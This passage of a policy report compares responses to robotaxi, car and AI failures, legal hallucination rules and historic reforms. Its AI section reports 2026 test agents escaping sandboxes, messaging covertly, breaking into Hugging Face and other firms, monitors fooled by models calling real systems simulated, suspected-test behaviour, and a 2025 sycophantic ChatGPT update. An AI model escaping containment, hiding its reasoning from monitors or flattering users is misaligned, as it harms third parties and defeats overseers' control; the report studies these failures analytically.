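| California's notices of noncompliance | July 2026 | Not directly | Repeated traffic violations |

### Waymo and the school buses

A software patch may not prevent the failure it was meant to fix. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an unusually good test case because school buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record cars passing them illegally. Drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, since children may be crossing.

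NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17, 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly for a school bus. On November 5, Waymo assured Austin's school district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. In a letter, the district listed five violations after that date. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year and demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when students travel. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

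Waymo told the district on November 17 that it had fixed the problem. A 20th violation followed on December 1, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Four days later, the company announced a recall. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Waymo had found a software issue that contributed to the violations and expected further updates to fix it. But the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

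Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles whose software might let them pass a stopped school bus despite its flashing lights or extended stop sign. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes these cars as removed from the road, but the remedy was a software update.

By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. Waymo had told the district in November that the problem was fixed, but the NTSB, which had opened its own investigation, lists incidents on January 12 and January 14. The update may still have helped, since the district recorded only three more violations in the eight weeks after December 1. But schools were closed for part of that time, and we don't know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update,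 so we can't tell whether they became less likely to pass one.

Human drivers make this mistake too. The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The magazine attributed the incident to human error in its headline, but the NTSB said on its page that it was still determining the cause. If someone working for Waymo contributed to the mistake, a software update would have addressed only part of the problem.

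On January 23, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry five days later, according to the NTSB. Training a car to obey a school bus's stop sign does not make it better at avoiding a child who crosses where there is no bus. The Austin district's request to keep the cars away during school travel hours would have addressed both dangers, but it would also have meant fewer rides. Atlanta's schools made a similar request.

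### A Chinese rule about advertising

China's government responded to a 2025 crash by changing what carmakers could tell their customers. On March 29, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. A driver-assistance system had been controlling the car as it approached roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over only seconds before the crash.

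Less than three weeks later, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and not to use remote software updates to test and improve them on customers' cars without approval. The advertising rule applied to every carmaker, whereas a patch would have improved only how one model handled roadworks. The rule addressed drivers' belief that the car could drive safely without supervision, which can be dangerous in any situation the software handles badly. Its effect is uncertain, since Uber's operator watched her phone despite weeks of training and plain instructions to watch the road.

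### Should the rules change after every crash?

Fodouop wants NHTSA to learn from crashes systematically, under a model called crash-adaptive regulation. The agency would use the data that driverless cars record to reconstruct each crash, analyze it in simulations, and update national safety standards accordingly. Lawsuits have done much to push the safety of ordinary cars above the legal minimum. But the few lawsuits over automated driving had been settled or dismissed on technical grounds, or were still pending, so they offered carmakers little guidance. Fodouop also argues that regulators with access to the data could find out what happened in a crash more cheaply than courts can.

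The Cruise crash, which happened the month the article was published, supports part of this argument. Fodouop had complained that NHTSA collected accounts of crashes through text boxes in a PDF form, even though the cars record millions of data points every second. Cruise's false report was one such account. If companies had to submit the underlying data, they would find it harder to leave out something like the dragging. NHTSA would still have to examine the data promptly, and Fodouop acknowledges that it has not built the capacity to do so.

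Crash-adaptive regulation could also produce patches faster without making cars safer in other ways. After their crashes, Uber and Cruise each reported that their new software would have handled the same situation, which is the easiest test to pass once a company has studied the crash. The simulations of Volvo's braking were more informative because they varied how the pedestrian moved. A regulator could go further and vary the road, the weather and the type of person or vehicle involved, so that companies would have to fix a general weakness to pass.

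The main objection to strict rules is that they may delay cars that are safer than human drivers. Fodouop warns that excessive strictness could lead to more deaths than leniency. The article cites a popular figure that human error causes 94 percent of road deaths. The federal research behind that figure attributed the last failure before a crash to drivers, which doesn't mean they were the only cause, and software also makes errors. Fodouop also blames Tesla's Autopilot for 80 percent of autonomous driving crashes, but according to the source cited, Autopilot was involved in 25 of the 31 crashes NHTSA was then investigating. Autopilot also needs a human driver to supervise it, so those crashes are weak evidence about cars that drive themselves.

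Waymo has better safety evidence. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in these results, but the federal reporting order gives outsiders some means of checking them. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, because at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that safety varies between operators, so Waymo's figures can't be applied to other companies.

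If Waymo's figures are roughly right, taking all its cars off the road because of the school buses could lead to more injuries, as passengers went back to human drivers. But a car can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault that its maker ought to fix. Regulators can limit the harm a response causes by matching it to the danger, for example by restricting the cars near schools at certain hours.

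In these American cases, officials mostly kept their responses narrow. Arizona suspended only Uber's tests. When California suspended Cruise, Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco.

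## Do AI developers fix more than the failure that was reported?

AI developers have no licensing board, but they share professional norms. The large companies test a model before they release it, publish some of the results, and increasingly write a public account when something goes wrong. Unlike lawyers and doctors, they can also change their product for every user at once. This makes a failure easy to patch, and it makes a broader repair possible if the company works out why the failure happened.

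### Glue, rocks and liver tests

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. People were soon sharing one that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza and another that answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the glue recommendation came from a discussion forum. The answer about rocks came from satire that a geological software company had republished, and few serious pages addressed the question because hardly anyone had asked it before.

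Google wrote that it looks for updates that help with broad sets of queries, including new ones, rather than "fixing" queries one by one. It made more than a dozen changes, which included trying to detect nonsensical questions, drawing less on satire, relying less on users' posts where they could mislead, and showing fewer overviews for some health queries. These changes covered more than the reported failure, since they could also keep a joke about another food out of the overviews. But most of them were based on the assumption that the problem was nonsensical questions and unreliable sources.

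The errors reported in January 2026 were different because they appeared in answers to a sensible question, what the normal range is for a liver blood test. The overviews gave ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported experts' fears that people with serious liver disease might wrongly think they were healthy.

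Google removed the AI overviews for two queries the *Guardian* had reported, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that the removal covered only specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. Slightly reworded versions, such as "lft reference range", could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

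An overview for a reworded question may be correct, so its appearance doesn't prove that the same error survived. It does show that the removal depended on how people phrased the question, even though the fault was in the answer, and patients don't all use the phrases that a journalist tested.

Google would not discuss individual removals and said it focuses on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). It may well have been working on a broader fix, and removing a dangerous answer in the meantime is sensible. In 2024, Google had also said that it removed individual overviews that broke its content policies, and that it had found such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. But a misleading answer can comply with every policy, so outsiders can't use that figure to judge how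 often the overviews are wrong.

### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

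OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the mistake. During training, a set of reward signals determines which kinds of responses the model will produce more often. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

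OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published principles for model behavior discouraged it. In Argyris's terms, the principles were OpenAI's espoused theory, and the launch tests were closer to its theory-in-use.

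Adding a sycophancy test afterward addressed only the reported failure, but OpenAI also promised broader changes. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and users seemed happy. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early. These promises revise the assumption that a model people like must be good for them, so as stated they are a clear case of double-loop learning.

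OpenAI's list of improvements doesn't mention conversation length, and most of the items are pre-launch checks, which can miss harm that builds up over months of use. Restoring the earlier version could not have solved this problem either, because Adam Raine, whose parents later sued over his long conversations with ChatGPT, had died two weeks before the update. In August 2025, nearly four months after announcing the new checks, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Its earlier promise to consider reliability in general was broad enough to cover this, but someone still had to think of testing conversations with hundreds of messages.

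### Agents that left their tests

Developers test whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could help with cyberattacks. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that unknown agents had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI identified them as its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very difficult test problems had escaped their sandbox, exchanged messages without authorization and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

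Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered other organizations' systems in three cases, and it urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. It later found a fourth case. The models did not need to break out because Anthropic's testing contractor, Irregular, had left an internet connection open by mistake. Irregular's tests also allowed an OpenAI model to break into a real website, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and a Meta model to break into a real company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

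OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic to look for its own version of the failure before anyone had accused it of one, and Anthropic published what it found within nine days. Publishers and consultants, by contrast, were still printing invented references two years after *Mata*. The comparison somewhat favors AI developers, because they are a handful of companies running similar tests, in some cases through the same contractor.

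OpenAI had been slower to learn from its own early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team blocked the route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 agents had found another way out. The leaders of that response had not realized that agents were communicating to get around restrictions, so they repaired the service without addressing the behavior.

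Both companies already had stronger protections outside of testing. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work had not covered tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners.

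OpenAI responded by requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Anthropic built monitors that block an attempted escape, end the test and alert a person. Outside testers with access to Anthropic's less restricted models must now agree to check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each problem can be solved, and tell the model what is off limits.

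Sealing the sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not change a model's willingness to cause harm. Teaching a model to accept failure and say so could help with any task that can't be done.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That test is easy to pass after studying the incident, as were Uber's and Cruise's simulations of their own crashes. Anthropic got a more informative result from a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions Claude Mythos 5 took in the worst of the incidents, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of them.

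### What the newer models did

Anthropic then tested several models in simulations based on the incidents. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted area. Another was a set of ordinary software and data tasks that the models could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in the real incidents, and the last two rows show newer models.

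| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. In the hacking exercise, however, they did no better than the two older models, so most of that improvement was a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result. The second column is more encouraging, because the newer models did better than all three predecessors and the tasks were not about hacking.

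Anthropic credits the decline in biased reasoning to training changes it had made for other reasons, so this improvement was not simply a response to the July disclosures. It blamed the incidents partly on such reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, but had not tracked it closely until it investigated. If Anthropic's explanation is right, general work done before the failure became public protected the newer models better than earlier ones, although not completely.

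Anthropic had also removed some of that protection from Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked, and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when people preferred the new model and the warning signs were faint. It had described the problem publicly in 2025, but that evidently did not stop Anthropic from repeating it.

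Anthropic also looked for a cause that other models might share by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this variant attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Developers who remove such flawed tasks from training may therefore prevent more than one kind of misbehavior. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training explains everything that went wrong.

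Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

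Suspicion matters because a model may act differently when it thinks someone is checking. The measured rate combines two kinds of scenario:

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the rest. Suppose it suspects a test in 90 percent of scenarios and behaves well in all of those. A measured rate of 3.1 percent would then mean that it misbehaved in 31 percent of the rest. The measured rate could be the same if suspicion made no difference. The overall rate can't distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications for ordinary use, where a model presumably has less reason to suspect a test.

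Tests could also overstate the harm a model would do in real use. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation, and it mostly carried on when researchers edited the record to make that less plausible. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. So a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation doesn't reliably predict how it will behave, and researchers can't simply adjust test results up or down to allow for it.

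Developers can make their tests more realistic, but they also need to compare the results with what models do outside the tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in simulations, but an outside tester observed it exploiting a weakness in a real sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Although one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, it shows that a score of zero in simulation did not guarantee the same behavior in a real sandbox.

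### Would a larger accident bring broader safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic both described the 2026 incidents as warning shots. In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough that they can recover and prepare for something worse. Some people expect such accidents to lead to the broad safeguards that arguments alone have not produced.

The case for this expectation is much like Birkland's account of focusing events. Before an accident, anyone who wants costly precautions has to argue from systems that do not exist yet, but afterward they can point to a detailed record of what a real system did. Every company and government also learns of the accident at about the same time, which may make it easier for competitors to slow down together when none wants to do so alone.

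Some of the reaction in 2026 supports this. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible, and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more coordination. Repairing a sandbox would not have required any of this. But both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

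Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in October 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His evidence was the response to COVID-19, which killed millions of people. He thought the pandemic should at least have led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments did not ban it, even though few people work on it, much of it depends on public money, and no large industry defends it. He expected an AI accident to achieve even less, because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

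Soares considered two replies and found neither convincing. One was that AI might go well with only modest help from governments. The other was that people who take the danger seriously will hold more senior positions by the time an accident happens.

A better reply is that COVID-19 was an ambiguous warning about laboratories. Nobody has established that research caused the pandemic, and people who think the virus came from animals have no reason to treat it as an argument for a ban. The cause was much harder to dispute in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and accepted responsibility. The US government also did eventually act on the research. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work while officials wrote stricter rules. That weakens the claim that nothing would change, but it took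 more than five years and covered only one country's funding. If AI keeps advancing at close to its recent pace, a safeguard that arrives five years after an accident may be designed for systems nobody uses anymore.

One early political response to the 2026 incidents gives some support to both sides. On July 23, two days after OpenAI identified its agents, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This would apply whatever had gone wrong, so the bill goes far beyond fixing the reported failure. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion,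 so the breach gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had already written.

The breach does not seem to have changed the bill's duty to report serious events, where a change mattered most. That duty excludes events that happen during structured testing, which is when OpenAI's agents got out. Congress could therefore pass the bill in response to the breach and still not require companies to report a similar one.

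The 2026 incidents are a weak test of Soares's argument, because they exposed data and credentials but injured nobody, and a deadly accident might provoke a much stronger reaction. But people who expect a warning shot to lead to better safeguards can always say the last one was too small. They could make their prediction testable by stating beforehand how much harm it would take, which safeguards should follow, and how soon.

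## How long does each kind of response take, and what sets the pace?

People acted within days or weeks of most of the failures described so far, but statewide or national rules usually took one to three years. Few people measured whether anyone's practice had changed.

The table shows the time from the first wide report to the first response of each kind. The count starts at the crash for car crashes and at the October 2025 federal inquiry for Waymo. The fourth column includes only rules for a whole state or country, so it leaves out Arizona's suspension of Uber and California's suspension of Cruise. Empty cells mark responses with no documented date, though some of those responses may well have happened.

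| Failure | First action by a person or company | First official guidance | First statewide or national rule | First measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, May 2023 | 3 days | 6 months (state), 14 months (national) | 3 years | About 3 years (court rulings) |
| Tessa's diet advice, May 2023 | Under 1 day | | | |
| Setzer's death, reported October 2024 | | About 1 year | 12 months | |
| Raine's death, reported August 2025 | Same day (a promise) | 2–3 months | 7 weeks | |
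| Bromide poisoning, August 2025 | Same day (doctors' advice) | | | |
| Epic's sepsis model, June 2021 | 17 months | | 2½ years | About 5 years (accuracy only) |
| Uber crash, March 2018 | 1 day | 4 months | 3 years, 3 months | |
| Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | | | Under 3 weeks | |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | 5 weeks | | 2 years, 9 months | |
| Waymo and school buses, October 2025 | Within 19 days | | | About 3 months (uncertain) |

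A response that came after a failure wasn't necessarily caused by it. California's chatbot law appears twice, for Setzer and for Raine, and the gap in Raine's row is only seven weeks mostly because the bill was already close to passing. The federal crash-reporting order may have been a response more to a later Tesla crash than to Uber's. The disclosure rule for hospital software covered far more than sepsis and may have had little to do with the Michigan study.

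Only three rows have an entry in the last column, and in all three someone was keeping count. Austin's buses, for example, already had cameras. Charlotin started his database almost two years after *Mata*, so an improvement in 2024 could easily have gone unnoticed. Lawyers may also have contributed to the fall he found in 2026, since Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes it to awareness of hallucinations as well as to better models.

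### Three years in law, mostly spent waiting

*Mata* has the fullest row. It begins on May 27, 2023, with Weiser's *Here's What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT* (2023) in the *New York Times*. Judge Starr issued his standing order three days later. The same day, in Above the Law's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When A Lawyer Relies On ChatGPT* (2023), consultants who teach lawyers about AI said they planned to make the story a permanent part of their course. They had already been telling lawyers to check everything ChatGPT produced. At a hearing in early June, Schwartz told Castel that his firm had put safeguards in place, Fortune (2023) reported.

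California's bar approved guidelines almost six months after the *Times* story, and the American Bar Association issued its opinion after fourteen months. The association's opinion was the first for the whole country, but regulators in several states and the patent bar wrote their own, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Florida's Supreme Court adopted its rule on May 28, 2026, three years and a day after the story.

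The local orders that the Supreme Court of Florida replaced were only months old, including one that Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit issued in February 2026. The court called them a patchwork, acted on its own initiative, and invited comments only afterward, for 75 days. The justices were therefore responding to other judges at least as much as to *Mata*, and they acted within a few months of those judges' orders, though three years after *Mata*.

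The Tenth Circuit took only nine weeks to go from a published proposal to a final rule, including time for comments, though it may have worked on the text privately for much longer. The proposal came more than three years after the *Times* story. The Fifth Circuit posted its own draft on November 21, 2023, according to the heading of its collected comments (Fifth Circuit, 2024). If it had adopted that draft in June 2024 instead of dropping it, the first AI rule in a federal appeals court would have come about a year after *Mata* rather than three and a half years after.

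### Acting alone, and under an old duty

Nearly all the fastest responses came from people or organizations that could act without anyone else's agreement. Starr could write an order for his own courtroom, the eating disorder charity could switch off Tessa, and Uber could park its cars. But these responses had limited reach. Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) identified only four orders like Starr's by August 2023, although later counts found more from the same months.

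China's industry ministry acted quickly even though its rule covered every carmaker, which suggests that speed depends more on how many people must agree than on how many a rule affects. But acting alone does not guarantee speed. Epic controlled its own sepsis model but took about 17 months to release a new version, because rebuilding a model takes much more work than writing an order.

An existing duty can speed up one response and slow another. Starr relied on Rule 11 when he required lawyers in his court to attest that they would be responsible for whatever they signed, whether or not AI had drafted it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative AI Required by Texas Judge* (2023). The American Bar Association could likewise explain old duties rather than create new ones. But the same duties gave opponents of the Fifth Circuit's proposal their best argument,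 as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reported. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* warned lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an offense.

Chatbot companies had no comparable professional duty toward suicidal users, and California created one within a year of the first report of Setzer's death. That fits the idea that a gap in the law makes a new rule easier to justify. Driverless cars don't fit this pattern, because Uber had to tell regulators little before its crash, yet the federal reporting order came more than three years later.

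### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a problem can suddenly get everyone's attention without any change in policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, summarize his account as three streams that run largely independently:

- In the problem stream, attention jumps to an issue, sometimes because of a focusing event.
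- In the policy stream, specialists slowly revise possible solutions until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.
- In the politics stream, elections, public mood and interest groups give officials a reason to act or to leave things alone.

A policy window is the brief period when all three come together. Most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention moves on faster than people can write a good solution from scratch. People who want a change therefore prepare it in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. A small change can be enough to open a window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the appointment of a single judge as an example of a change in the politics stream.

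Starr's order fits this account well, since he was already drafting it. *'Prone to hallucinations and bias'* (Meyer, 2023) quotes his two reasons for distrusting AI in legal briefs, that it hallucinates and that it is biased. *Mata* illustrated only the hallucinations. Starr's argument about bias was that programmers, unlike lawyers, swear no oath to set their prejudices aside.

In the other cases, a ready draft was neither necessary nor sufficient for quick action. Padilla introduced California's chatbot bill after the news of Setzer's death and still got it signed within the year. The Fifth Circuit had a complete draft and abandoned it.

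Kingdon's account is also hard to prove wrong. Once a law has passed, one can always conclude that a window was open, so a useful test would have to identify the window beforehand. Researchers applied the account at least 311 times between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether anyone can turn it from a flexible metaphor into something with measurable parts.

### Thalidomide and the bill that was waiting

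The best example of a window comes from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries recommended to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz announced in November 1961 that he suspected the drug.

American regulators had never approved thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. But according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company seeking approval had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The agency linked birth defects in 17 American children to the drug.

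According to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, and Congress had seemed ready to block his reforms. In July 1962 he alerted reporters to thalidomide to revive his bill. The FDA drafted new provisions to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, about three months after Kefauver went to the press and less than eleven months after Lenz's announcement.

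The law's most famous requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The drug was unsafe, and American law had required new drugs to be safe since 1938. Other provisions addressed the harm much more directly. Companies now had to give the agency detailed plans for clinical trials, and doctors running the trials had to record who received the drug. Congress also ended the automatic approval of applications that the agency did not reject in time.

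Congress dropped Kefauver's proposed price controls, the FDA notes in another history of the law. The broader rules reduced new drug approvals from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 a year over the next decade. Some of the drugs lost this way presumably did not work, but these averages can't show how many would have helped patients.

### Libby Zion and nineteen years of argument

In March 1984, 18-year-old Libby Zion entered a New York hospital with seemingly minor complaints and died a day later. Her father, the journalist Sidney Zion, blamed the hospital and campaigned for years against the long hours and weak supervision of residents, the doctors in training who had treated her.

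*Libby Zion*, by the medical historian Lerner, traces the reform to a grand jury that declined to indict the doctors but sharply criticized the hospital. A state commission led by the physician Bertrand Bell worked for 18 months and reported in 1987. New York's rules took effect on July 1, 1989, more than five years after Zion's death. They limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours in a shift, gave them a day off each week and required senior doctors to supervise them around the clock, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1989).

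The rest of the country took another 14 years. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which oversees American residency programs, set similar national limits from July 1, 2003, but averaged the 80 hours over four weeks. The long delay had not produced a well-tested rule. There was still little evidence that tired residents endangered patients, according to an account published by Oxford University Press (2014).

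Many doctors resented the state for regulating what their profession had always managed, and some feared that residents would start to think like hourly workers. Bell told Peradotto, in a University at Buffalo profile, that colleagues stopped talking to him and that he lost his administrative job because of the affair. The argument was mostly about hours, although his commission had put more weight on supervision.

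Zion's case does not fit well with the idea that windows are brief. Her death drew attention years before anyone had a finished solution, and it remained useful to reformers because her father and the grand jury kept returning to it. A determined family may be able to keep a window open or reopen it.

### Victims, opponents and repeated failures

An identifiable victim seems to matter most when politicians decide. Megan Garcia testified for the California bill, and Raine's name helped get it through the legislature. No patient became publicly associated with the sepsis model's missed cases, and the first binding rule that might be connected to it took two and a half years. But Elaine Herzberg, the woman Uber's car killed, was widely known by name, and Arizona did not change its general rules. *Mata* had no sympathetic victim, yet a judge responded in three days. Zion was clearly identifiable,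 yet residents outside New York waited 19 years.

Organized opposition explains more of the slow cases. Doctors resisted limits on their trainees, and lawyers objected to the Fifth Circuit's draft. Law360 reports that officials are moving toward shelving national rules for AI in federal courts after objections from lawyers and judges. But opponents can also narrow a rule without delaying it. In California, legislators won over some opponents by weakening the chatbot bill, so it still passed quickly.

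Repeated failures gave reformers more chances to push for rules. The Tenth Circuit proposed its rule because filings with AI errors kept arriving. In July 2026 the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas issued *Standing Order MC-11* (2026), which quotes *Mata* on the harm done by fake opinions and notes that AI often invents authorities. By then, more than three years after the *Times* story, nobody could still call that failure a freak accident. No similar crash followed Uber's for years, so campaigners had fewer occasions to ask for a rule.

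### What ten famous failures can't show

The table includes only failures that people heard about, and several of those became better known because a response followed. Failures that brought no response are therefore largely missing. Editors of the AI Incident Database tagged responses to very few of its incidents, so the table is a very poor guide to what usually happens after an AI failure.

The ten failures are also too few to show which factors cause a quick response. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and some of the failures share the same law. Finding the strongest factor would require many more failures, chosen without regard to how well known they are.

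Averaging the filled cells would also be misleading. The average would usually be too short because it leaves out responses that have not come yet. Legislators could still respond to Waymo's school bus violations, for example. A fairer comparison would follow every failure reported in a given year for the same length of time, and count those that never led to a rule.

### Were the fast responses narrower?

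Companies usually made fixes quickly. Cruise's recall and Waymo's school bus updates are the clearest examples. Engineers can repair a fault quickly when they know exactly what went wrong, and a company under pressure has good reason to announce the repair at once.

How quickly a rule or piece of advice appeared had little to do with how broadly it applied. China's advertising rule and the advice from the doctors in the bromide case were among the fastest responses, and both could also help against other kinds of failure. American legislators passed the thalidomide law quickly, and it covered much more than that drug because Kefauver's bill already did.

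Slow responses varied just as much in scope. New York's limits on residents' hours could prevent many mistakes besides those made in Zion's care. The American Bar Association's opinion covered many duties, including communication with clients, as UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains. Florida's justices had almost two more years of AI errors to consider, but the duty they added covers only legal authorities.

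## In older industries, did learning from one accident prevent different ones?

Almost nobody has measured whether people who use AI became safer after a famous failure. Airlines, coal mines, gas pipelines and rocket launches have much better records, so researchers can check whether an organization that had an accident later had fewer. They have also studied how drug companies behave after a serious error. Only the airline and pipeline studies sorted failures by cause, which is the most direct way to find out whether learning from one accident helped prevent different ones.

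| Industry | Sample and period | Outcome | Causes separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | 310 airlines with 1,346 accidents and incidents, 1983–1997 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | Yes, into 23 kinds |
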